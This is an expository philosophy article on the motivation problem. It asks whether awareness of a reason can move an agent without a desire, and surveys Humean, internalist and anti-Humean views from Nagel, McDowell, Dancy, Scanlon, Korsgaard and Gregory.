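# Does recognising a reason move an agent to act? Internalism, externalism and the motivation problem

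## What has to be explained when a fact moves an agent

The philosophical theory of motivation deals with how being aware of something leads a person to act on it. A driver sees a red light and brakes. A woman hears that her brother is ill and books a flight. Each acts because of how things are, or seem to be. People also form beliefs, intentions and emotions because of what they notice. Philosophers disagree about what produces these responses. The Humean tradition, named after David Hume, holds that awareness never moves anyone without a desire. Its opponents, many of whom look back to Kant or Aristotle, think awareness can sometimes move people without one. The dispute also matters to moral philosophy, because what people think is right or wrong is among the things that move them, and philosophers have drawn conclusions about the nature of morality from how it does so.

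### One party, two responses

In *The Humean Theory of Reasons*, the philosopher Mark Schroeder gives an example of two people who respond differently to the same fact. There will be dancing at a party tonight. Ronnie likes to dance, but Bradley cannot stand even being near it. If both know about the dancing, the news draws Ronnie to the party but not Bradley, who if anything now has a reason to stay away.

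The motivation problem is the question of why awareness of an apparent fact leads an agent to form a particular attitude or to act. An answer should explain why the same apparent fact moves Ronnie but not Bradley, and why it moves Ronnie to go to the party rather than, say, to complain about the noise.

Schroeder himself uses the pair to ask what reasons there are. He claims that the dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley, because of some difference in what the two men like, want or care about. If that is right, Bradley is not overlooking anything when he stays at home, and this limits what the case can show about motivation. Someone who thinks that awareness of a reason is enough to move people can reply that the men respond differently because only Ronnie is aware of a reason to go. A harder test needs a fact that is a reason for both men. Schroeder's example is that Katie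 needs help, which he takes to be a reason for anyone to help her, whatever that person is like. If both men hear that Katie needs help and only Ronnie gets up, a difference in their reasons cannot explain why.

The ordinary, successful case needs explaining as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation*, people ordinarily feel some pull towards what they judge right, and the pull shifts when the judgement does. Someone who thinks she should keep a promise rather than help a stranger feels drawn to keep it. If she changes her mind about which comes first, she will ordinarily feel drawn to help the stranger instead. David Copp and some others doubt that the pattern is this regular. Hardly anyone now defends the stronger idea, which J. L. Mackie found in Plato, that knowledge of the good would override every contrary inclination. And many beliefs seem to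 have no pull of their own. A person can believe that an antibiotic will cure an infection and feel no inclination to take it, for instance because she does not have the infection.

The British philosopher John Broome asks how beliefs about what we ought to do cause us to intend to do it. He calls this the motivation question, and it is the closest relative of the motivation problem that has an established name. Broome's answer, as Southwood (2016) sets it out in *The motivation question*, is that people can bring themselves to form the intention by a special kind of reasoning, which Broome calls enkratic, after the Greek word for self-control. Southwood finds problems in Broome's accounts of "ought", of enkratic rationality and of the reasoning itself. The motivation problem, though, starts earlier than Broome's question, when the agent learns the fact. An agent who believes that she ought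 to do something has already drawn a conclusion about what the facts favour. Ronnie may never have drawn one, and may simply hear about the dancing and look for his shoes.

### Kinds of reason, and why the facts are only apparent

The word "reason" has several senses in this literature. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action or attitude. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which an agent acts or forms an attitude, whether or not it is a good reason. The same consideration can be both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity may both favour the tax and persuade the Chancellor to introduce it. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will profit her husband's low-sugar drinks company.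 Her motivating reason is then not a normative reason for her, as Chancellor, to introduce the tax, even though there is a good normative reason to do so.

An explanatory reason is anything that explains why an agent responded as she did, even if it neither favoured the response nor figured in her thinking. Shakespeare's Othello shows why the term is useful. Othello kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has deceived him into believing that she has been unfaithful. His motivating reason, the consideration in light of which he acts, is that Desdemona has betrayed him. This cannot be a normative reason, because she has not betrayed him (and a betrayal would hardly have justified killing her). An observer would explain the killing by mentioning that Othello believed her unfaithful, or that he was jealous. His jealousy is an explanatory reason but not a motivating one, because he does not treat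 it as a point in favour of killing her.

The motivation problem concerns apparent facts, meaning whatever seems to the agent to be the case, true or not. Something moved Othello to act even though Desdemona had not betrayed him, and he could not have told by reflection that his case differed from one in which she had. If the problem were only about facts, it would exclude his case.

This way of speaking takes a side in a dispute about usage. Cunningham (2021), in *The matter of motivating reasons*, describes a traveller who misreads his watch, thinks he has only fifteen minutes to reach the terminal when he has an hour, and runs. "Factivists" deny that he ran for the reason that he had only fifteen minutes, because nobody can act for the reason that something is so unless it is so. "Anti-factivists" say that he did run for that reason. A related dispute concerns whether a motivating reason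 is a mental state of the agent, such as the traveller's belief, or the thing he believes. Cunningham argues that both disputes look merely verbal at first sight. Everybody agrees that the traveller believed he was short of time, that he treated this as a reason to run, and that his state of mind caused the running, so the parties seem to differ only over which item to call "his reason". But he thinks that the natural arguments for anti-factivism, and for identifying reasons with mental states, bring in a substantive and mistaken picture of rationality. One can use the anti-factivist's vocabulary without accepting those arguments. Stating the problem in terms of apparent facts also leaves open the possibility that knowing a fact moves people in some way that merely seeming to know it does not.

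Philosophers also distinguish subjective reasons, which depend on what the agent is aware of, from objective reasons, which do not. Suppose Freddie and Ronnie both like dancing, but only Freddie has heard that there will be dancing tonight. Both have an objective reason to go, but only Freddie has a subjective one. Ronnie's staying at home raises no puzzle about motivation, because he doesn't know about the dancing. Having a subjective reason doesn't guarantee having a motivating one, since Freddie may know about the dancing, like dancing, and still go to bed.

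All of this applies to attitudes as well as actions. The fact that an election is coming can be a reason to register to vote and also a reason to fear that things will get worse, and it seems to favour the fear in the same sense as it favours registering. Cunningham extends the term "motivating reason" to attitudes, while allowing that it may sound strained there; Scanlon's term "operative reason" avoids the awkwardness. Singh (2019), in *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*, proposes a single account for action and belief, and takes it to generalise to anything else that people do or think for reasons. Whether or not one account covers all these cases, they raise the same problem, because in each of them awareness of something leads to a response and it is fair to ask why.

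### What "desire" means

Another of Cunningham's characters, Cassidy, has promised to meet an acquaintance for dinner. She does not much feel like going, but she intends to because she promised. Does she want to go?

In the narrow sense of "desire", which is close to ordinary speech, Cassidy does not want to go. A desire in this sense is something like a craving, a liking or an attraction to a prospect, and Ronnie has such a desire to dance. In the broad sense Cassidy does want to go, because "desire" here covers any state that moves a person to act, including a cool commitment to keeping one's word. PhilPapers' summary of *desire and motivation* describes this as a fairly technical use of the word, and it is the usual one in debates about motivation.

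Philosophers often define the broad sense by direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so if Ronnie believes there is dancing and there is none, he should give up the belief. But if he wants to dance and is not dancing, the desire tends to make him change the world to fit it. The philosopher Michael Smith uses this contrast to argue for the Humean position.

That position, the Humean theory of motivation, is the thesis that desire is necessary for motivation and that belief alone is not sufficient. (Whether Hume held it is disputed.) How much the thesis claims depends heavily on what "desire" means. Cassidy looks like a counterexample if the word is used narrowly, but if it is used broadly the thesis risks becoming trivial, since anyone who acts has, by definition, been in a state that moved her. Thomas Nagel pressed this point in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), arguing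 that to ascribe a desire to a person is sometimes only to repeat that a consideration moved her. If a Humean wants the desire to explain something, it has to exist before the awareness of the consideration, or at least contribute something that the awareness did not supply. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether desires are "needed" comes from people who have not settled this.

### Two theses called internalism

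The word "internalism" names two different theses about motivation, and each has an externalism opposed to it.

Judgement internalism holds that anyone who judges that she has a reason to act, or that she ought to act, necessarily has some motivation to do so. *Normative Judgments, Motivation, and Evolution* formulates the dispute for normative judgements in general, but most of the literature concerns moral ones. Strandberg, in *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation*, describes the link that internalists assert as analytically necessary, meaning that it follows from what a moral judgement is, as being unmarried follows from being a bachelor. Externalists about judgement accept that moral judgements usually move people but deny that they necessarily do. On their view, somebody could sincerely judge that she ought to repay a debt and have no inclination to repay it. Smith defends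 a weaker internalism that allows for such a person, provided she counts as practically irrational.

Reasons internalism is the thesis that a fact is a normative reason for an agent only if it is suitably related to her motivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), an entry on internal and external reasons, illustrates this with Max and Caroline, who are deciding whether to eat at a restaurant called the Alcove. Caroline mentions the enormous onion rings and Max mentions the parking. Both feel pulled in each direction, which is some sign that these really are reasons. Internalists think that a relation of this sort always holds, but they differ widely over what it is. Some require the agent to actually have a desire that the action would serve. Others require only that she would feel some motivation if she were well informed, or if she deliberated properly.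 Externalists about reasons hold that at least some reasons bear no such relation to motivation. They can agree that reasons often move people, and explain this by desires or dispositions that some people have and others lack. Bernard Williams, the philosopher most closely associated with internalism, defended it by arguing that a reason must be able to explain what someone does.

Othello's case shows how judgement internalism differs from reasons internalism. He presumably judges that he has a reason to kill Desdemona, and he is wrong. A judgement internalist still expects his judgement to come with some motivation, but reasons internalism does not apply, because he has no such reason. Conversely, a person may have a reason that she has never thought of, perhaps because a letter has not arrived. Reasons internalism then places a condition on what could move her, while judgement internalism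 does not apply, because she has made no judgement. Some writers also use "reasons internalism" for the claim that if an act is morally wrong, there must be a reason not to do it. That claim is a thesis about morality, usually called moral rationalism.

### Three claims that seem not to fit together

Much of the modern debate grew up around a puzzle that Smith made famous in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Each of these claims has something to be said for it:

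1. Moral judgements are beliefs.
2. Anyone who makes a moral judgement necessarily has some motivation to act on it.
3. Belief alone cannot motivate. Motivation takes a desire as well, and beliefs and desires are distinct states, so that having one never guarantees having the other.

Suppose Cassidy judges it right to keep her promise. If moral judgements are beliefs, her judgement is a belief. If moral judgement necessarily brings motivation, anyone with that belief has some motivation to keep the promise. Motivation requires a desire, so anyone with the belief must also have the desire. This contradicts the last claim on the list, that no belief guarantees a desire.

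Non-cognitivists avoid the problem by denying that moral judgements are beliefs. They hold that a moral judgement expresses a desire or something like one, which explains how it moves the person who makes it. According to Eggers (2015), in *The motivation argument and motivational internalism*, philosophers widely regard this as the most powerful argument for non-cognitivism and generally agree that its main idea goes back to Hume. Externalists about judgement instead deny that there is a necessary link between moral judgement and motivation. Anti-Humeans, among them Nagel, John McDowell, Jonathan Dancy and Scanlon, keep the link and reject the Humean theory. Some of them think that a moral belief can move a person directly. Others think that it first produces a desire and that the two then work together, so they can agree with Humeans that a desire is always present when someone acts, but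 disagree about where it came from.

The claims only seem inconsistent, because much depends on what "necessarily" means. On Smith's weaker internalism, a person can have the belief without the desire, as the Humean theory requires, but is then irrational. This reconciles the claims only if a belief can make it irrational not to form a certain desire, which many Humeans doubt.

Less of this carries over to Ronnie than one might expect, because the puzzle is about moral judgements and he need not have made one. His belief that there will be dancing is plainly a belief, so the non-cognitivist's solution, which is to deny that the judgement is a belief, is not available. No one would claim that this belief necessarily moves whoever has it, since Bradley has it too without being moved. The dispute over the Humean theory remains, namely whether Ronnie's awareness had to combine with a desire to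 move him and, if so, which desire.

### Three answers, and what a good one must do

Answers to the motivation problem fall into roughly three groups. On the sufficiency view, an agent's awareness of the fact explains the response without any further desire, provided the agent is of the right kind. On the specific-desire view, each response depends on a desire for something that the fact bears on, such as a desire to dance. On the general-desire view, one standing desire or aim, such as to do what there is reason to do, connects every recognised reason to a response. A recognised reason is any fact that the agent represents as counting in favour of a response.

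These labels are only descriptions, and the borders between the views are not sharp. Cassidy, for instance, might set off for dinner because remembering a promise is enough to move someone who understands what promises are. She might instead go because she cares about keeping promises in particular, or because she wants to do whatever there is reason to do and sees that her promise is a reason. In the debate over moral judgement, James Dreier has suggested that externalists could appeal to a second-order desire, a desire about what to desire. Zhang (2021), in *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation*, objects that the relevant desire is part of what it takes to be rational, so externalists cannot use it. The general-desire view faces a similar worry. If every rational agent has the standing desire just by being rational, it is hard to say how the view differs from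 the claim that awareness is enough in an agent of the right kind.

Whichever answer is correct, it has to explain why people differ. Two people may both believe that giving to famine relief is a duty, yet one writes a cheque to Oxfam while the other feels no inclination to. Humeans naturally say that the two have different desires. Anti-Humeans look for a further difference in belief, or for a competing motive that has overpowered the moral one. The sufficiency view cannot explain the difference if "an agent of the right kind" just means one who responds to reasons when aware of them. Its defenders may be tempted by that definition because it protects the view from counterexamples.

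A good answer must also show how the response made sense to the agent. Suppose that the news of the dancing excites Ronnie so much that he trips on the stairs. His awareness caused the fall, but he did not fall for a reason. When he leaves for the party, the dancing is what makes sense of going from his point of view. Boswell's *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good* discusses one explanation, the old doctrine that an agent acts for a reason only where she sees something good. The paper defends this doctrine against Kieran Setiya's objection that merely seeing an action as good does not make it intelligible. A related proposal, the taking condition, requires the agent to take the consideration to be a normative reason for what she does.

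An account of motivation must also allow for more than one kind of mistake. Othello and the traveller are wrong about the facts. Someone else may have the facts right but be wrong about what those facts favour, like a man who correctly notices that a stranger has jostled him and treats this as a reason to hit back. Both kinds of mistake are common, and the people who make them act for reasons in the motivating sense. An account on which only real normative reasons could move people could not explain either kind.

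Finally, an answer should not require people to think more than they actually do. The traveller sees his watch and runs without stopping to reflect that he wants to catch his flight, or that the balance of reasons supports running. Humeans can allow for this. In Schroeder (2010), *Précis of Slaves of the Passions*, the psychological state that explains Ronnie's reason is a background condition and not part of the reason itself, so Ronnie can think about the dancing and not about his own desires. This requirement is harder to reconcile with the demand that the response make sense to the agent. The obvious way to meet that demand is to have her judge that the fact favours what she does, but people in a hurry and small children seem to act for reasons without making any such judgement.

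## The view that awareness of a fact is enough to move an agent

According to the sufficiency view, the traveller's belief that he is late is enough to explain why he runs. Katie's case is harder to explain this way, because Ronnie and Bradley both hear that she needs help but only Ronnie gets up.

Defenders of the view disagree about what the agent has to be aware of. Nagel, McDowell and Dancy think, with variations, that seeing how things are can be enough. Scanlon and the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard think that the agent has to be rational and see the fact as a reason. Some other philosophers hold that seeing a reason is itself a desire.

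Defenders of this view all have to deal with the Humean theory, on which a desire motivates the agent and a belief about means directs that motivation. The theory is usually said to require that the desire and the belief be distinct. Tanyi (2013), in *Pure Cognitivism and Beyond*, adds that both must be real states of mind, and not just ways of describing somebody who acts. Nagel doubts that the desire is always a real state, and McDowell doubts that it is always distinct from the belief. Dancy accepts that the desire is real and distinct but denies that it does any of the motivating.

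### Nagel's motivated desires

In *The Possibility of Altruism*, Nagel distinguishes unmotivated desires, which simply come over people, from motivated desires, which people arrive at for a reason. Hunger is unmotivated, since lack of food causes it and nobody decides to be hungry. A woman who wants to go shopping because she has noticed that her refrigerator is empty has a motivated desire.

Nagel then grants the Humean that a desire is present whenever someone acts intentionally, but argues that this doesn't undermine his own view. Philippa Foot, who accepted the argument, illustrated it with a man who goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. Although he isn't hungry now, it is correct to say that he wants to avoid being hungry tomorrow. On Nagel's account, this is correct only because the thought of tomorrow's hunger moves him to shop. Whatever explains the shopping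 also explains the desire, and that explanation may involve only what the man believes about tomorrow. The desire is then "only a logically necessary condition" of the belief's moving him. That he has the desire follows from the fact that the belief moves him, but the desire doesn't help to move him.

Adrian Piper's *Nagel's Internalism* gives the example of someone who takes the admission test for American law schools. Saying that she wanted to take the test explains very little until we know why she wanted to, and once we know, that desire becomes redundant in the explanation. In this case she has a further desire, to go to law school, but Nagel claims that such explanations need not always end in a desire. Someone who buys food for tomorrow may be moved because he thinks of himself as a person who persists through time, so that tomorrow's hunger is as much his as today's. Nagel treats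 altruism similarly. Someone who fully grasps that she is one person among others, all equally real, can see another person's pain as a reason to act without first being fond of that person.

So Nagel can explain how people act prudently or kindly when they feel no inclination to. But his explanation depends entirely on the step from "the desire follows from the description" to "the desire does nothing", and Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, argues that this step is a mistake. He compares it with the conceptual truth that if John is a son, he has or had parents. It would be absurd to conclude that John's parents played no causal role, since they caused him to exist. In the same way, if acting on a belief about means entails having a desire for the end, that may be because nothing counts as acting on such a belief unless a desire has helped to cause the action.

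Pigden considers a more modest interpretation of Nagel that an audience in Reading suggested to him. On this interpretation, Nagel only meant to stop Humeans from arguing that a desire must be among the causes of an action because "she desired it" follows from "she did it for that end". Pigden replies that this would not achieve Nagel's aim of showing that selfish people are making some kind of mistake. The modest conclusion still matters for the motivation problem because it leaves open the possibility that a belief moves someone without the help of a desire, though it gives no reason to think that this ever happens.

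Pigden takes a desire to be the ground of a complex disposition, which suggests what evidence of a desire would look like. If the shopper wants not to be hungry tomorrow, he will also tend to accept a neighbour's invitation to dinner, and to try another shop if the nearest one has closed. A man who went shopping because he believed it would prevent hunger, but had none of these other tendencies, would be acting on the belief without the desire. Pigden thinks that such a man is conceivable but would be psychologically weird. That seems right, and it means that the ordinary shopper has a desire in a substantial sense. Pigden's criticism therefore defeats the claim that the desire is a shadow, but Nagel could accept this and ask where the desire came from. If the thought of tomorrow's hunger produced all these tendencies, then the desire is real and is also an effect of the awareness. Piper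 makes the related point that even if motivated desires are identifiable events in the mind, a belief or judgement may still have caused them.

A more direct argument for the sufficiency view appeals to introspection. In *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, Piper argues that it is counterintuitive to insert a desire between the awareness of what a situation requires and the action. An agent may examine her motives carefully and find no such desire, and the only reason to insist that she had one is the assumption that nobody acts without one. This argument has some force against Humeans who think of desires as feelings, but much less against those who think of them as dispositions, because people have many strong desires that they hardly ever notice. For example, most people very much want not to torture anyone, but few could report that desire as an experience.

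### McDowell on seeing what a situation requires

In *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978), McDowell adopts Nagel's argument. He argues that a person's view of the facts may be enough by itself to show the favourable light in which they saw their action. We credit them with a desire only because we already take them to have acted for that reason. Pigden complains that McDowell offers no other argument for the claim that beliefs alone can move people, but McDowell does add something about what this view of the facts is like.

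McDowell describes a kind person as sensitive to what situations require of her, and he compares this sensitivity to perception. She differs from other people in how she sees the situation, not in having an extra, kindly desire in response to the same neutral facts. On his view, anyone who saw a situation exactly as she does would find a reason to act as she does. He also thinks that what she sees can "silence" other considerations, so that the attractions of staying comfortably at home, for instance, do not count at all against going to help. *Categorical Moral Requirements* (2022) defends this account, including McDowell's claim that moral reasons do not depend on the agent's desires.

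On this view, Bradley doesn't see Katie's situation as Ronnie does, even though he can repeat the sentence "Katie needs help" and would pass any ordinary test of whether he understands it. Their awareness only seemed to be the same. The worry is that the only support for this diagnosis is the difference in behaviour it was introduced to explain. If every failure to respond shows that the person didn't really see, no case could count against McDowell's view.

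Margaret Little, whose work Tanyi discusses, offers an analogy. Someone looking at a pointillist painting may suddenly see Marilyn Monroe's face in the dots, then lose the image a moment later while still believing that the dots depict Monroe. Seeing the face and believing it is there are different states, even though she accepts the same propositions in both. Little thinks that people can likewise believe an act is right without seeing it as right, and that only seeing it that way guarantees motivation. If she is correct, Ronnie and Bradley should differ in more than whether they act. Someone who sees the face can also point to the jaw, and Ronnie should similarly be quicker to notice that Katie is embarrassed to ask, or that the help Bradley suggests would make things worse.

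Little, following McDowell, explains this seeing by saying that the virtuous person sees the situation as part of a whole conception of how to live, which no set of rules could capture. Tanyi finds this account not detailed enough and adds Sabine Döring's theory that emotions are a kind of perception. Fear of a snake represents it as dangerous, and can persist even when you know that the animal is a harmless slow worm, just as two lines of equal length can still look unequal after you have measured them. You also cannot separate what the fear represents from how it feels. On this proposal, Ronnie's concern for Katie would be his way of seeing that she needs him. This explains why the seeing comes with motivation, since it is hard to deny that emotions move people, and why a belief can outlast the motivation that once accompanied it.

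Tanyi leaves open whether a desire or the feeling in the emotion moves the agent. He holds that the account is anti-Humean either way, because the motivation is inseparable from the perception. A Humean will probably think that this concedes most of her position. She said that moving people takes more than a cool registering of facts, and Tanyi's perceivers have something more. They still disagree about whether the feeling and the representation are one state or two that usually occur together. Another question is whether any of this describes actual people. Cadilha (2019), in *An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons*, argues that McDowell's picture of practical rationality is too intellectualist and fails on empirical as well as philosophical grounds. Ordinary decent people often see clearly that a friend needs them and also want to spend the evening at home. McDowell can call them less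 than fully virtuous, but then his account of the virtuous person's motivation doesn't yet explain theirs.

### Dancy's pure cognitivism

Nagel and McDowell both allow that some actions depend on an independent desire. Jonathan Dancy objects that this makes their theories hybrids, and that a hybrid theory needs an explanation of why some beliefs can move people unaided and others cannot. His alternative, which he calls pure cognitivism, is that only beliefs motivate. In *Moral Reasons* (1993) he describes the beliefs as a pair, one about how things are and the other about how they would be if the agent acted. On his view the agent also has a desire, but it is just the state of being motivated by those beliefs.

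Tanyi reconstructs the argument from Dancy's later book *Practical Reality* (2000). In a shortened form it runs:

1. What motivates an agent explains her action.
2. Being motivated is a different thing from what motivates her. It needs explaining, just as the action does.
3. Nobody has a desire without being motivated accordingly.
4. So to desire something is to be motivated.
5. So what motivates her is not a desire, and must be a belief.

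Some of the appeal of this view comes from Dancy's claim that desires are usually responses to features that seem to make things worth having. If so, a desire looks much more like something that needs a reason than like a source of motivation.

Tanyi attacks the argument in two places. He denies that the fourth step follows from the third. Even if desires always came with motivation, that would show only that desiring entails being motivated, not that the two are identical. A Humean could say that desires always come with motivation because they produce it, in which case the desire would be what motivates after all.

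Tanyi also denies the third step, using an example from Daniel Friedrich. Harry is attracted to Paula and wants her to fall in love with him. A friend advises him to buy flowers and new clothes and to listen attentively to her. Harry refuses, because he wants Paula to fall in love with him without his doing anything to bring it about. Acting on this desire would be self-defeating, so Tanyi argues that Harry has the desire but no motivation to act on it.

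Tanyi considers whether Dancy's replies to some cases of desires that people cannot act on also work for Harry. Dancy points out that a man who wants to die peacefully in his bed is not motivated to die now but has some motivation to do things that make such a death more likely. Harry has no such steps available, since any step would spoil what he wants. Dancy also suggests that people with desires they cannot satisfy feel frustrated, which is a sign that they are motivated but cannot act. But Harry need not be frustrated, because he chose the restriction himself. Tanyi also rejects the suggestion that Harry is motivated because he would act if he came to believe that some action of his could bring about what he wants. If we may change an agent's beliefs so freely, Tanyi argues, we can credit anyone with any motivation. On that reasoning, Gandhi would have been motivated to commit mass murder,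 since he would have tried to if he had come to think it desirable.

Tanyi rejects the reply that Harry has only a wish, because people can wish for things that could not happen, whereas Paula may well fall in love with Harry. He also argues that Harry's state would count as a desire on most of the main theories of desire. For example, Harry takes pleasure in the thought, his attention keeps returning to it, and it seems good to him.

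Harry's case is good evidence that having a desire is not the same as being motivated to act. It does not show that motivation requires a desire, because Harry has a desire without being motivated, whereas the Humean theory denies that anyone can be motivated without a desire. The objection that entailment is not identity is a more serious problem for Dancy, because it removes his argument that the desire cannot be what moves the agent. His conclusion may still be true. Tanyi himself thinks some anti-Humean theory is probably true, and he offers the emotion-based account as one that Dancy could accept.

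It is also unclear how far Dancy and the Humeans disagree. Darwall (2003) points out in *Desires, Reasons, and Causes* that Dancy agrees that a desire must be a necessary part of whatever led to the action, and denies only that the desire is what motivated it. Dancy uses "motivating reason" for what the agent acts in light of, whereas Michael Smith uses it for the combination of desire and belief that explains behaviour as directed at a goal. Each could adopt the other's vocabulary without giving up much. Darwall still thinks the dispute is partly substantive, because behaviour can be directed at a goal in a broad sense without being done for a reason. He thinks Dancy is right that taking something as a reason is central to action in a way that Humean accounts fail to bring out.

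### Recognising a reason, in a rational agent

If an agent must take a fact as a reason to be moved by it, awareness of the fact alone may not be enough. T. M. Scanlon's version of the sufficiency view starts from the judgement that one has a reason. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that a rational person who judges that she has compelling reason to do something normally forms the intention to do it, and that the judgement is a sufficient explanation of both the intention and her acting on it.

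Scanlon argues for this view partly by looking at cases in which a desire seems necessary. A thirsty man has a dry throat, believes that water would relieve it, and sees the prospect of relief as a reason to drink. Scanlon thinks these things are enough to motivate him, without a separate desire. On his view, what people ordinarily call a desire is mostly a matter of attention. Someone has a desire "in the directed-attention sense" when her attention is persistently drawn to considerations in favour of a thing. Such desires affect what people do by making certain things look like reasons.

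This version can deal with the dancing case quite easily, since only Ronnie judges the dancing to be a reason to go. An obvious objection is that he judges this only because he likes to dance. Scanlon can agree, and say that Ronnie's liking for dancing helps make the evening worth attending, since he would enjoy himself. His enjoyment is then one of the facts he responds to, and it does not follow that his desire moves him to respond. The version also covers mistakes, because a false judgement about reasons can move someone just as a true one can. It has trouble explaining the small children and people in a hurry who seem to act without making any such judgement.

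In *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986), Korsgaard separates two doubts. The first is about what reason can require of us, and in particular whether it can require anything beyond taking the means to what we already want. The second is about whether reason can move us to act. Humeans often seem to argue from the second doubt to the first, claiming that since reason alone cannot move people, it can only find means to their ends. Korsgaard replies that the doubt about motivation has no independent force. If there were rational principles about which ends to have, then a rational person would be someone whom those principles could move. A Humean who denies that there are such people is assuming that there are no such principles, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

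She supports this by looking at means and ends, which Humeans think their view can easily explain. Suppose a patient wants to recover and believes that only an operation will cure him, but is so terrified that he feels no inclination to arrange it. He has both a desire and a relevant belief, but they move him only if his motivation passes from the end to the means, and in some people it sometimes doesn't. So Humeans too must say that a desire and a belief lead to action in someone who is thinking and functioning as he should. Adding a further desire to take the means to one's ends would not help, because that desire could also fail to move him. Any account must accept that some states of mind lead to a response without another state to make them do so. Scanlon claims that a judgement about reasons can be one of them.

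A Humean can answer the part about means. Perhaps desiring an end partly consists in having some motivation towards whatever one believes would achieve it. If so, the patient's desire already explains why he is normally drawn to the means, without a separate principle of reason. Nothing comparable seems true of judgements. Judging that one has a reason to act does not obviously consist even partly in having some motivation to act, or at least people disagree about whether it does. Humeans therefore need not concede that Korsgaard's case and theirs are exactly alike, though this does not refute her.

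Korsgaard's requirement on reasons is fairly weak. Reasons must be able to move people in so far as those people are rational, but they need not always do so. Rage, grief, distraction and depression can interfere, much as they can prevent someone from accepting the conclusion of an argument whose premises she believes. Proctor (2010), in *How moral knowledge motivates*, defends a similar, broadly Kantian account of morality. On his account, moral truths are truths about reasons for action that exist whether or not anyone recognises them, and people acquire motivation by responding to those reasons appropriately. He treats moral reasons as contributing to a decision alongside other reasons, and does not claim that they always outweigh the others.

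### Recognition that is already a desire

In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Gregory (2017) defends a bolder proposal, that to desire to do something just is to believe that one has a normative reason to do it. On this view, there is no gap between the judgement and the desire because they are the same state. A man who believes that he has reason to buy a new scarf, because he has lost his old one, thereby wants to buy a scarf. The reasons need not be moral, and both the desire and the believed reason can be weak.

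Gregory's proposal is attractive because it lets him accept, in slightly altered form, all three claims in Smith's puzzle: normative judgements are beliefs, they can motivate, and only desires can motivate. These claims are compatible if some beliefs are desires. The proposal also explains why desires respond to evidence. If you offer someone a spare plane ticket to China and ask whether she wants it, she will think about the sights, the food and the weather rather than wait for a sensation.

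Many philosophers have thought that no state could be both a belief and a desire, because the two have opposite directions of fit. They call such a state a "besire", often disparagingly. PhilPapers lists those who accept besires as one of the two main camps opposed to the Humean theory. Smith objects that a besire would have to respond to the same discovery in opposite ways. If we learned that something was not so, the belief part ought to disappear and the desire part ought to persist. Gregory, like Little and others, answers that the state concerns two different propositions. It represents as true that I have reason to buy a scarf, and it represents as something to be made true that I buy one. Discovering that I haven't bought a scarf gives me no reason to give up the belief, because I never believed that I had. This seems to me the right kind of answer to the logical objection, though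 it does not show that any actual state has both roles.

The proposal has difficulty explaining hunger, addiction and animal desire. Hunger appears to be a desire to eat, and nobody reasons her way into it. Gregory separates the feeling in the stomach from the desire for food, and notes that someone on a religious fast may have the feeling without the desire. Addicts crave a drug that they think they have very little reason to take. Gregory suggests that a weak desire may be motivating them far more strongly than it should, or that a drive more primitive than desire compels them. Cats seem to want milk and seem to have no beliefs about reasons, so he must say either that they have a very dim grasp of what a reason is or that they have drives but no desires. He can give these answers, but together they make "desire" a narrower and more intellectual notion than most Humeans had in mind.

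Gregory thinks his view is still better than Scanlon's, on which desires are closer to appearances. Scanlon describes himself eagerly reading computer advertisements every Tuesday while judging that he has no reason to buy a new machine. Gregory doubts this description because Scanlon surely thinks he has some reason, since new machines are faster and more fun, and because his desire is probably weak even though it keeps coming to mind. Gregory's own example is a trailer for *The King's Speech* that made the film look excruciatingly dull. After friends and reviewers told him the film was excellent, he wanted to see it, although it looked no better to him than before.

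This helps less with the motivation problem than one might hope, because Gregory also separates desire from motivation. He says that desires can motivate people but don't always do so, just as beer can make people drunk but doesn't always. His view can therefore allow for weakness of will, in which a person has the desire but lacks the motivation. But it also means that recognising a reason is enough to give someone a desire and not enough to move them. If Bradley believes that he has reason to help Katie, then he wants to help her, but if he doesn't act, we still have to explain why.

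Non-cognitivists also identify recognition with desire, but deny that recognition is a belief. Núñez explains that this view accounts for the tie to motivation and spares them from having to say what normative facts are or how anyone could know them. In a second paper, *Are All Normative Judgments Desire-Like?*, Gregory (2017) gives what he considers the best argument for the position. Normative judgements can motivate, and only desires can motivate, so normative judgements are desires. The first premise is only that normative judgements can motivate, so the argument allows for people whose judgements sometimes fail to move them.

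He then argues that the conclusion is too general. If I judge that I ought to go to Sweden, I am probably somewhat inclined to go. But I may judge that you ought to go and still much prefer that you shirk your duty and stay. Judgements about what others should do don't seem to be desires. The claim that desires are beliefs about one's own reasons avoids this difficulty because it identifies only some normative judgements with desires. Non-cognitivism supports the sufficiency view only in an odd way. Non-cognitivists agree with Humeans that only desires move people, and make recognition sufficient by counting it as a desire.

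### When two people know the same thing

The standard objection to the sufficiency view is that if Ronnie's awareness had been enough to move him, the same awareness would have moved Bradley. It didn't, so Ronnie must also have had something else, and a desire is the natural candidate.

McDowell would deny that the two were aware of the same thing, and Scanlon could add that only one of them judged Katie's need to be a reason. Dancy accepts that their awareness may be the same, but he thinks a state can motivate in its own right without doing so every time. He also distinguishes what explains an action from the conditions that enable the explanation to work. If England had sunk beneath the waves this morning, he could not have done what he did today, but England's staying above water is not part of why he did it. Similarly, Ronnie's awareness may explain why he got up, even though it would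 not have moved him if he had been severely depressed, or perhaps a different sort of person.

The distinction is sound, and Humeans need it too. Two people can share a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and one may still do nothing because she is exhausted. If a difference in response always proved that something was missing from the explanation, a desire and a belief would not be enough to move an agent either. The objection also shows only that Ronnie and Bradley differ in some way, and the difference could be that Bradley is distracted.

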